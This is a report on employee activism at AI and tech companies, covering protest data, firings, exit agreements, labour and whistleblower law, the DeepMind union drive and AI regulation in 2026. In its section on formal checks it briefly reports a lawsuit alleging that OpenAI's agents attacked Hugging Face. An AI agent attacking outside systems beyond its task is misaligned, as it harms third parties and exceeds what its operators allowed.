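The best-known record of these protests is Collective Action in Tech, an online archive that Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan built. They searched a news database for words such as "petition" or "strike" close to words such as "employee" (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024, *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*), and they also accept contributions from the public. Each entry must involve at least two workers acting together on a matter of wider public concern.

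The archive held more than 300 actions from 2010 to 2020, the decade that included Project Maven. Only 25 involved AI, and ten of those were protests against particular contracts, too few to give a reliable success rate for such protests. Seven American companies account for 58% of all entries, partly because Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched only in English.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan use the 25 AI cases to explain why workers protest. In their account, someone notices a harm, and managers then decide whether it counts as one and what to do about it. Workers turn to collective action when they dispute those decisions. They may argue that the system harms them directly, that they should have a say over what they make, or that they understand the system better than their managers do. Boag and colleagues, who also worked from an archive of protests, see collective action as a "countervailing force"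 within powerful companies.

Abdalla found the 153 actions at Google and Microsoft by searching through 11,859 newspaper articles published up to March 2025. Seven actions concerned AI ethics, five concerned immigration enforcement and five concerned censorship. Together with the protests over war and Palestine, these make up about a quarter of the total.

The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell. Abdalla suggests that harsher treatment of protesters may have discouraged others, but also that newspapers may simply have reported fewer protests. About 40% of the actions also appear in Collective Action in Tech. The two collections use different definitions, since Abdalla includes people who acted alone, but such a modest overlap suggests that each misses many actions.

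Abdalla also writes that successes have become rarer. The cases in earlier sections fit that view, but the newspaper collection cannot confirm it, because Abdalla recorded the type and cause of each action but not its result.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *No Simple Fix*, come closer to measuring success. They studied 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which an AI system harmed people who worked for the company or platform using it, such as delivery drivers managed by an algorithm. They counted a harm as fixed if the employer corrected the system, stopped using it or compensated the workers. They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which suits samples too small for ordinary statistics, to find combinations of conditions that tended to go with a fix.

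Employers fixed the harm more often when the workers had recognised expertise in the matter or were hard to replace. Workers with neither advantage had less success and usually needed a court or a regulator. This supports Belfield's emphasis on scarce skills and suggests that the success of well-paid engineers is a poor guide to what drivers or content moderators can expect.

An employer can often fix a harm to its own workers without losing a customer. People whom an army or immigration agency watches with the same company's software have less leverage because they have no labour to withdraw. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warn that their incidents come from press reports, and that professionals can reach journalists more easily than precarious workers can.

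Protest may have effects besides winning concessions. Sum and colleagues cite research in which taking part in social and ethical activism strongly predicted whether technology workers also organised over their own working conditions. A failed petition might therefore make workers more willing to form a union. But the same people may be drawn to both kinds of activism, in which case the petition made no difference.

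### Why success rates mislead

Most boycotts never reach a national newspaper. UT News' *The Emerging Downside of Consumer Boycotts* (2017) reports that the six largest American papers mentioned only 213 between 1990 and 2007, or about 12 a year. Yet The Holmes Report's *Boycotts Contest or Cave* (1992) cites experts who estimated that American companies faced more than 300 organised boycotts at any one time. The second figure is a guess and may include very small campaigns, but the difference is large.

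Media attention makes a concession more likely, so the boycotts that researchers can find are probably the more successful ones. In a hypothetical example, newspapers cover 30 of 300 boycotts, and ten of those 30 succeed. A researcher who relies on newspapers will report a success rate of 33%. If only 14 of the other 270 succeed, the rate across all 300 is 8%.

Case studies are even more selective. Belfield, Abdalla, and Sum and colleagues all mention Project Maven, and Belfield says the examples are meant to illustrate an argument. As Baron puts it, the boycotts people remember "are generally the ones that worked".

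Other errors make activism look less effective than it is. In 2011 an activist shareholder group's resolution asking McDonald's to replace its foam cups failed. Within two years the company was using paper cups in its American restaurants, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?*. A table of shareholder votes would list this as a defeat. As Baron pointed out, the counts also leave out companies that give way early to avoid a protest.

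As at Microsoft, executives have reason to deny that protesters influenced them, so researchers who rely on companies' statements will count too few successes. They will count too many if they rely on campaigners, who have reason to claim influence.

Several groups often press a company at once, as employees, investors and the press did at Microsoft over Unit 8200. Separate studies of each group could all count Microsoft's decision as a success, so one decision would be counted three times.

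Activists also choose their targets. King and Soule found that protesters tended to pick large companies with weak cash flow that other protesters had already targeted. If campaigners are good at spotting companies that are about to concede, a high success rate partly reflects their skill in choosing targets. King and Soule adjusted their estimates for the choice of target and got much the same results, but such adjustments depend on assumptions about how activists choose.

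### What a better test would need

A fairer test would start with a list of campaigns drawn up before anyone knew how they would end. For each one, researchers would record the demand and decide in advance what would count as a promise, a changed decision or a lasting change. They would include unreported campaigns, which would probably require help from unions and campaign groups.

Measuring the effect of activism requires comparing companies that were targeted with similar companies that were not. A campaign group with 40 similar suppliers to target and enough staff to approach 20 could pick the 20 at random, then compare how many in each group changed their policies. The facial recognition audits came close to this because they named some companies and not others, though they didn't choose them at random. Studies of shareholder votes use a similar idea when they compare proposals that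 narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed.

Even if researchers chose campaign targets at random, they could wrongly conclude that the campaigns had no effect. Companies that were not targeted may change their conduct in response to what happened to a competitor, which would make the two groups look alike.

For a single decision such as Google's on Maven, the best evidence would be internal documents from before and after the protest. If managers had already planned to leave the project, the petition deserves little credit. Such documents seldom become public without a lawsuit. To learn whether anyone was better off, researchers would also have to follow the people affected for years after the announcement, including anyone affected by a new supplier's product.

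### When a rival takes over the work

Palantir took over much of Project Maven after Google left. A simple formula shows how much such displacement can matter:

**Net harm avoided = D × (1 − p × q × s)**

Here D is the harm the original company's product would have done, p is the probability that a rival takes over, q is how harmful the rival's product is compared with the original, and s is the share of the period during which the rival's product is in use. If the rival starts late, s falls. The formula assumes harm is spread evenly over time.

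All the figures below are invented. They describe a five-year project that would have done 100 units of harm.

| Invented case | p | q | s | Net harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few capable rivals; any replacement starts two years late | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 86 |
| A slightly weaker rival probably steps in after a year | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 42 |
| An equal rival steps in after three months | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |
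| A rival with weaker safeguards steps in after three months | 1 | 1.3 | 0.95 | −24 |

The same concession could prevent most of the harm or make it worse, and a headline about the company backing down would be accurate in all four cases. Only changes that would not have happened anyway count as effects of the protest. If there was an even chance that the company would have dropped the project without a protest, the expected benefit in the second case falls from 42 to 21.

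The effect of a worse replacement is hard to predict. A less accurate facial recognition system may find fewer of the people an agency is looking for, but it may also lead to more mistaken arrests. Someone who objects to all such surveillance might welcome the less accurate system, while someone worried mainly about wrongful arrests would not.

Displacement becomes very likely when there are many capable suppliers. If each of n rivals would independently accept the work with probability a, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ. With three rivals that are each 50% likely to accept, the chance is about 88%. With eight rivals, it is about 83% even if each is only 20% likely to accept. The signers of "We Will Not Be Divided" were trying to lower these odds.

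Defenders of activism can point out that real companies do not decide independently. One refusal may make the next easier, as the Maven organiser Kim argued. Some evidence for this comes from the clothing industry. According to the campaigning magazine Ethical Consumer, other sports brands improved their practices after the campaign over conditions in Nike's supply chain, perhaps fearing that campaigners would target them next. Here a protest against one company influenced its rivals instead of sending them its business. But the magazine also says that Nike still faces criticism over workers' rights and that auditing has proved largely ineffective, so the brands' policies may have improved more than conditions in the factories.

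Norms can also weaken again, as Google's return to military work shows. Delay is a more dependable benefit, since a customer usually needs time to find and test a replacement. A year's delay could prevent most of the harm if the software is for a war that ends within two years, but very little if an agency will use it for decades. Higher costs can also help, because a customer that has to pay more may buy less, but an agency with a large enough budget will pay the higher price.

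When activism only moves a data centre to another town, it may prevent almost no harm overall, though it may prevent more if the new site has fewer neighbours and more water.

Some workers would refuse even if they were sure a rival would take over the work. Abdalla quotes Hasan Ibraheem, a former Google engineer who concluded that working for a company he considered complicit in the war in Gaza made him complicit too, although his own job was not military. On this view, workers should stop taking part whatever happens next. That is a reason to resign, but it does not make resigning any more useful to people in Gaza.

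The studies of boycotts and share prices follow the company that activists targeted, so they cannot show what its customer did next. Measuring displacement in the case of Unit 8200 would require finding out where the recordings went, how long they were unavailable and whether officers can search them as easily as before. The people who know are in the Israeli military and at its suppliers, and both have reasons to keep quiet.

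## How do companies weaken employee activism, and what protects it?

Technology companies have dismissed protesters, restricted the forums where they organised and used contracts that forbid criticism. American labour law protects staff who protest about their own working conditions far better than it protects staff who object to a product, and whistleblower laws mainly help people who report danger or lawbreaking. Staff at Google DeepMind in London are seeking a legally recognised union, but even if they win recognition, the law will not require Google to bargain over its military contracts.

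### Dismissals and the reasons companies give

Two organisers of the 2018 Google walkout, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, told colleagues in April 2019 that the company was punishing them for it. Stapleton said managers had threatened her with demotion. Whittaker said she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to keep her job. Google denied retaliating, and both women left that summer.

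In November 2019 Google dismissed four engineers, some of whom had protested against its work for Customs and Border Protection. Google said they had searched for and shared colleagues' documents in breach of its data security rules. The engineers said Google was punishing them for organising. A year later the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organise, accused Google of unlawfully monitoring and dismissing staff. The case also revealed Project Vivian, an internal effort that one Google lawyer described as a way to convince employees "that unions suck". Google maintained that the case was about security rather than unions.

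Timnit Gebru, who had worked on the Gender Shades audit, was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team when she lost her job in December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. She set conditions and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. Google treated this as a resignation and ended her employment at once, citing an email to colleagues in which she criticised its record on diversity. Gebru says Google fired her. More than 2,000 employees signed a protest letter, and Sundar Pichai apologised for the distrust the episode had caused, but Google did not take her back.

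Google dismissed about 50 people after the April 2024 sit-ins against Project Nimbus, citing disruption and safety. It said protesters had stopped colleagues from working and entering offices, and its head of security wrote that some co-workers had felt threatened. Pichai told staff that Google was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". Organisers said the company had also dismissed bystanders, which Google denied.

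Microsoft dismissed two employees who interrupted its 50th-anniversary event in April 2025, and another who interrupted Satya Nadella's speech in May. In August it dismissed four more over an encampment on its campus and the occupation of Brad Smith's office. Smith said the occupiers had shut other people out and hidden phones in the room as listening devices. Microsoft cited serious policy breaches and safety concerns.

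The companies' explanations are most convincing for the occupations, which can frighten colleagues and stop them from working. Those explanations do not fit the dispute with Gebru, which began with a research paper. No one has measured how far dismissals deter other employees. Microsoft's dismissals in the spring did not prevent larger protests in August, but those protests involved a small group. Other employees, such as those with a mortgage or a work visa, may have decided to keep quiet, and a count of protests would not include them.

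### Fewer places to organise

The Maven campaign spread through Google's internal social network and mailing lists. In August 2019 Google issued guidelines against disrupting the workday with political arguments. That November Pichai replaced the weekly all-staff meeting, where employees could question executives, with a monthly one about business. He blamed a "coordinated effort" to leak what people said at the weekly meetings. In 2020 the company required moderators for its larger discussion groups.

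Microsoft began blocking internal emails that contained words such as "Gaza" and "genocide" in May 2025, according to The Verge. The company said it wanted to reduce political emails to thousands of people who had not asked for them.

Such rules can protect employees from harassment and unwanted messages, but they also make it harder for an employee with a concern to find out whether others share it.

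Secrecy about contracts can also delay a protest, as it did with Dragonfly. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some military work secret, but this means staff usually object only after executives have signed the contract.

### Layoffs and the threat to resign

Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, its largest layoff until then. More recently it has offered buyouts to employees who leave voluntarily. Since June 2026 these offers have reached Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, according to *Google expands voluntary exit offers to Europe, Canada and Japan* (Stanciuc, 2026). The July petition asked for buyouts, which staff generally prefer to compulsory layoffs. But buyouts also pay the unhappiest employees to leave, and some of them might otherwise have stayed and complained.

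AI may be weakening the position of younger engineers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford University found in American payroll data that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. They linked the fall to AI, though higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of it.

There is no good evidence that companies cut jobs in order to silence protest. The cuts reduce employees' leverage whatever the motive.

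DeepMind is an exception within Google. Employees interviewed in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) say that it has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry about losing researchers. These employees want a union now, before the company can claim that AI could replace them too.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped organise the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign and expected to lose a stake worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

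Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

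OpenAI had little to lose by conceding, since enforcing the clause would have brought more bad publicity than most former employees could cause. Refusing would have worried current staff, many of whom had most of their savings in the company. The release was in writing, so a former employee could show it to a court.

In July 2024 whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

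### DeepMind's lifetime clause

Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026 over military contracts, broke a similar clause when she spoke publicly. She had been ready to be dismissed, but she told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that "being sued by Google is different". Her case led other British employees to check their contracts, and many found that they too had promised never to criticise Google.

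The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. Dozens of staff had joined an internal discussion of the clause, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). One employee told the newspaper that if Google could not enforce the clause, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

Headlines about a U-turn cover several different steps:

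| Group | What Google has done | What has not changed |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | Removed the part of the contract that continued the ban after they leave | No reported change to the ban while they work there |
| Current UK staff | An executive told them Google would not enforce the ban against people who criticise it after leaving | The clause was still in their signed contracts in early November |
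| Former UK staff | The same statement covers them | No reported written release |

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) cites a company spokesperson for the change for new hires and says employees also want Google to amend the older contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* also says the older contracts had not changed, and quotes Google as saying it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". According to Steinhorn, Google was "looking to" amend the older contracts by 1 December, but there is no report that it has done so.

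Google has therefore changed the contract for new hires but only made a promise to everyone else. If it broke that promise, a former employee who had relied on it could ask a court to enforce it, but would first have to argue the case against one of the world's richest companies. Deleting the clause from the older contracts would remove that risk.

British law already voids such a clause where it would prevent a "protected disclosure". This is a report of something such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety, and the worker must reasonably believe that making it is in the public interest. Stricter conditions apply when the worker goes to the press. A worker who says that a lawful contract with an army is immoral probably meets none of these tests, so the wording of the worker's own contract matters.

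### When US labour law protects a protest

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. It does not cover supervisors or independent contractors. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read the phrase broadly, but said that some causes have too little to do with employees' interests as employees to be protected.

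This test usually protects a protest over pay, harassment or forced arbitration, but probably not a demand that the company stop selling software to a foreign army, because that demand concerns the product and the people it may harm. Employees can strengthen their case by showing a real link to their own work, for example if the company secretly reassigned them to a weapons project.

Employees who criticise their employer's product in public also risk being lawfully dismissed. During a dispute over a new contract, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. The station dismissed some of the technicians, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because it considered the leaflets disloyal.

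In April 2020 Amazon dismissed Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, who had become well known for leading its employees' climate campaign. They had also criticised conditions in Amazon's warehouses during the pandemic and invited colleagues to hear from warehouse workers. Amazon said they had repeatedly broken internal policies. Officials at the National Labor Relations Board found the dismissals unlawful, and in 2021 Amazon agreed to pay the two women their lost wages. The law could help them because they had spoken up about working conditions as well as the climate.

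Since a 1939 Supreme Court ruling, workers who occupy their employer's property have also generally lost the act's protection. The people Google dismissed in 2024 filed a complaint with the NLRB, but those who had joined the sit-ins faced this obstacle as well as the question of whether Nimbus concerned their working conditions.

Even a strong case can take years. The NLRB can order reinstatement and back pay, but it cannot fine an employer as punishment. It also needs three members to decide cases. President Trump dismissed one member, Gwynne Wilcox, in January 2025, which left the board with too few members to rule for almost the whole year. The Senate restored the minimum in December 2025 by confirming two new members. Another member's term was due to end in August 2026, which would take the board below three again unless the Senate confirmed a replacement.

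### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws protect people based on what they report, whether or not they act as a group. Most cover reports of lawbreaking. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also covers reports of some AI dangers that may not break any law.

| Law or bill | Who is protected | What they can report | Can they go to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Not covered |
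| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025 | Employees and contractors | AI security weaknesses, lawbreaking and serious dangers, reported internally or to officials | Not covered |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Yes, if earlier reports brought no action or the danger is imminent |

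California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on how the company is handling a report. These employees can also go to the state's attorney general or federal authorities, and a contract cannot take that right away. But the law leaves out contractors and most ordinary engineers. An employee who learns of a danger outside their own job may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect that the law has been broken.

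None of these laws would do much to protect someone who objects to a lawful military contract. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so supplying such a system does not breach it. The laws offer more protection to a safety researcher who finds that a lab has ignored its own test results. Jacob Coxon's warning about Anthropic would probably have fallen outside SB 53, because he made it publicly and alleged no particular breach.

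### The union drive at DeepMind

DeepMind staff began trying to form a union after Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, which would give a union the right to bargain for a group of workers. Only existing members voted, so the result doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

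Computer Weekly reported that the staff's letter gave managers ten working days to recognise the CWU and Unite unions or agree to mediated talks. Google declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" but offered to meet through the public conciliation service Acas, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

After the talks failed, the two unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the independent tribunal that decides disputes over union recognition. WIRED, which saw the application, reported that it would cover about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind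 replied that it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who did not.

The CAC's guidance, *Statutory Recognition*, sets out what happens next:

1. A panel decides whether to accept the application. At least 10% of the proposed group must already belong to the unions, or about 100 to 120 people here.
2. If the company and the unions cannot agree on which jobs to include, the panel decides.
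3. If more than half of the group are union members, the panel can grant recognition without a vote. Otherwise it orders a secret ballot.
4. The unions win if a majority of those voting say yes.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed a rule that at least 40% of the whole group also had to vote yes, which would have meant at least 480 votes in a group of 1,200. Now, if only 500 people vote, 251 yes votes are enough. Organisers still hope that more than half of the staff will vote, since Google could more easily dismiss the demands of a union that won on a low turnout. If the unions lose, they cannot apply again for the same group for three years.

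During this process, staff have stronger protection than most of the protesters Google has dismissed. Once the panel accepts the application, neither side may threaten, dismiss or bribe workers to influence the outcome. If Google broke this rule and then ignored an order to remedy the breach, the CAC could declare the unions recognised without a ballot. It could do so immediately if Google dismissed a union official to influence the outcome.

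A separate change in the law has given unions a right to enter workplaces. Google has agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). The agreement gives Prospect access to staff but no right to bargain for them.

The ballot had not taken place by 1 December. Staff expect it in the coming months, and there is no report that the CAC has accepted the application.

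### Could a union win the right to refuse work?

The organisers want DeepMind to let employees refuse projects on moral grounds and to create an independent ethics body, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). If they win recognition, they also intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, WIRED reported.

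British law would not oblige Google to negotiate about any of this. Union recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) covers pay, hours and holidays, "and any other matters agreed by the parties". Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is already making this argument, and the official guidance supports it. The unions' *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK*, for a wider group of Google staff, describes the aim as bargaining over "Pay, Hours & Holidays".

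Google could still choose to discuss a right to refuse work. British law allows collective agreements on how an employer allocates work, so Google and a union could lawfully agree to a clause letting engineers decline weapons projects. A recognised union can make Google follow a bargaining procedure, but it cannot force the company to agree, even on pay.

A union could also threaten to strike. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI systems need constant upkeep and that labs "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think one was close. A British union is protected from a claim for damages only if it holds a proper ballot and the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms or the allocation of work. A strike called only to make Google abandon Project Nimbus would probably fail that test.

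A strike for a contractual right to refuse such work might pass it. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Another senior judge, Lord Cross, later said that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment merely by demanding a new term. DeepMind's engineers could reply that their demand is about what they themselves must build, but no British court appears to have ruled on a case like theirs.

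## Is activism one of the few checks on these companies, and should it be?

When AI lab employees made this claim in 2024, no American law dealt with the dangers of the most capable AI models. Three states have since passed such laws, and in June 2026 the federal government made Anthropic withdraw two models. On AI safety, activism is now one of several checks on these companies. It matters more for sales to armies and immigration agencies, because the government that could restrict those sales is usually the buyer. Whether employees should have this influence depends partly on what they demand.

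### The claim and its premises

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by 13 people, states this claim most precisely. It says that until governments oversee AI companies effectively, current and former employees are "among the few" people who can hold the companies accountable to the public. It does not make this claim about shareholders or residents.

Other writers make the claim more broadly. MIT Technology Review's *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (2022) described a movement, led largely by tech workers, that "has begun to check their power". Boag and colleagues call employees "a meaningful check" on companies that do not live up to their stated values. In May 2026, the journalist Garrison Lovely called AI workers "a rare bulwark" against authoritarianism in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

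Arguments that activism is one of the few checks on large technology companies all rely on some mix of three premises: formal checks are weak or slow, insiders see harm before anyone else does, and companies depend too much on their staff and public trust to ignore either. The Right to Warn signatories added that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special governance structures cannot overcome them.

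DeepMind's history supports that last point. Lovely recounts that when Google bought the laboratory in 2014, it agreed that armies would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would oversee any artificial general intelligence it built. The board met in 2015 and never again. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, but stayed after Google raised their pay.

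### Formal checks in December 2026

Most federal oversight of AI models comes from the president's officials. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that an executive order of June 2026 laid the groundwork for workable regulation but didn't make it mandatory. Soon after the order, on 12 June, the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although by October the administration had not published the framework or said which models it covered.

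This check is stronger than any petition, but unpredictable. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking. Officials with that much discretion can protect the public or punish a company they dislike, and a federal judge has found that they tried to make an example of Anthropic.

The administration also has a voluntary accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October its task force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed that the companies would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White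 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it has no penalties for missing a deadline.

Congress has been slower. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A draft bill from June might even have removed existing checks by overriding the three state laws on frontier AI (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

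Three newer bills, none of them law, would leave stronger state laws in force and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) considers the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

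State and European laws are further along:

| Law | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |
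| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Manage risks, keep records and ensure human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

The state laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing, which gives outsiders something to check but seldom stops a product. The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million.

Lawsuits can cost companies far more. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had used pirated books, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards had made it foreseeable that the company's agents would attack Hugging Face. But courts usually act after the harm, and a case can take years. Boards could act sooner, but at companies such as Alphabet and Meta, founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.

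### When the government is the customer

Formal checks have worked best when officials had no stake in the product. For example, two attorneys general kept OpenAI under its nonprofit's control and local councils have refused permission for data centres, and none of these decisions deprived an army or a police force of something it wanted.

Military AI is different because the Pentagon itself asked for the "any lawful use" term and punished the one leading lab that refused it. "Lawful" also covers a great deal, including buying personal data from brokers. Courts may not help much either. Berger points out that judges in many democracies defer to the government on national security, and doubts that watchdogs inside the security services can limit surveillance after an attack.

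Berger concludes that technology companies may be an important remaining check on state surveillance. If so, employees can check the government indirectly, through their influence on the company. This can fail at either step. Google's managers rejected their staff's demand in 2026, and Unit 8200 had reportedly backed up its data before Microsoft cut it off.

It is therefore still largely true that activism is one of the few checks on these companies' military and immigration contracts. This is less true of AI safety than it was in 2024 because other checks have been introduced, though many of them are new, voluntary or not yet in force.

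### Do insiders see harm first?

Often only a few employees know about a contested project. Most Google employees learned about Dragonfly from a news report in August 2018, and some discovered that they had contributed to it without knowing. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* describes an engineer who asked a vice president about the project. The vice president refused to say anything without what amounted to a verbal non-disclosure agreement, and the engineer left the team.

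Outsiders found some of the other problems. Academic researchers measured the errors in face analysis software, and reporters exposed Unit 8200's archive of phone calls with help from sources inside Microsoft. The premise is a good argument for protecting the few people who know about a harmful project, but a weaker one for relying on thousands of their colleagues, who may learn of it too late.

A few people can also cause a company trouble. In 2018 some influential Google engineers, later known as the "Group of Nine", refused to build an "air gap", which would have kept government data on physically separate machines. Boag and colleagues explain that Google needed it to compete for secure government contracts and did not want to alienate the engineers or go around them.

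AI labs may depend even more on a small number of specialists. Brookings' *Researchers united* repeats one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but notes that the number has since grown. Organisers at DeepMind have considered "research strikes", in which staff would hold back work that could greatly improve products such as Gemini but keep making minor updates to avoid detection.

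Lovely expects employees to lose this leverage once AI systems can do AI research themselves. If so, that leverage will disappear just as the systems become more powerful, which is a strong reason not to depend on it.

### Who gave employees the right to decide?

Critics see this influence as a problem. The headline of R Street Institute's *The power of the protesting employee* warns that low-level workers are taking over big technology companies. AI specialists are also few, unelected and very well paid. Even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in 2018, according to a newspaper report that Belfield quotes.

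Employee activists are unelected, but so are executives, and an engineer who refuses to build something is not governing anyone. This is a good defence of resignations and petitions, which leave the decision with the company. It works less well for the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, when staff overturned a decision by directors whose duty was to the company's public mission. It hardly works for a research strike that staff conceal, because neither managers nor the public can respond to a demand they don't know about.

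A second objection is that elected governments should decide military policy. If Google's engineers block software that an elected government has ordered for its army, they may be overriding voters. Berger has a similar worry about companies, and suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say when a company cuts off a security agency.

But control over an army does not normally include a right to any particular supplier's work. A government can use another supplier, and if it believes it needs the power to compel suppliers, it can ask the legislature for that power and defend it in public. Legislators have decided little about military AI, and officials and executives have settled most of the terms in contracts that voters cannot read. The objection would be much stronger if only one company could do the work, since its staff would then have a veto,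 but eight companies supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so no single company's staff has one.

Employees' activism may also serve their own interests. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause of the protests Abdalla counted at Google and Microsoft. According to Emily Mazo, a Columbia University researcher quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*, technology workers organised mostly around outside issues from about 2014 to 2019. In a 2026 campaign at Meta, by contrast, staff objected to the company collecting their data. Meta agreed to let them pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time.

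A demand can be right even if the people making it would benefit, and outsiders can usually judge it on its merits. Motives matter more when employees ask the public to trust them about facts only they can see. An employee is then easier to believe if they have given something up, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic before his shares vested.

Activists disagree with one another. Abdalla found no single political stance behind the protests and included Kevin Cernekee, a former Google engineer who told the press that the company had fired him for his conservative beliefs. In March 2019 Google appointed an outside council to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees demanded the removal of one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google dissolved the whole council nine days after appointing it. Some campaigners, such as the users who made OpenAI bring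 back GPT-4o, want fewer limits.

Legislators also disagree, but they have a procedure for settling their disagreements, whereas executives who receive competing petitions can choose which group to listen to. A union ballot partly solves this, because every member has one vote and the result shows how many are on each side. It still excludes everyone who does not work at the company, including people its products may harm.

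### Do the protesters speak for anyone else?

Employees who protest against military work in general are probably a minority of their profession. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States and reported in 2020 that most felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects for the Pentagon.

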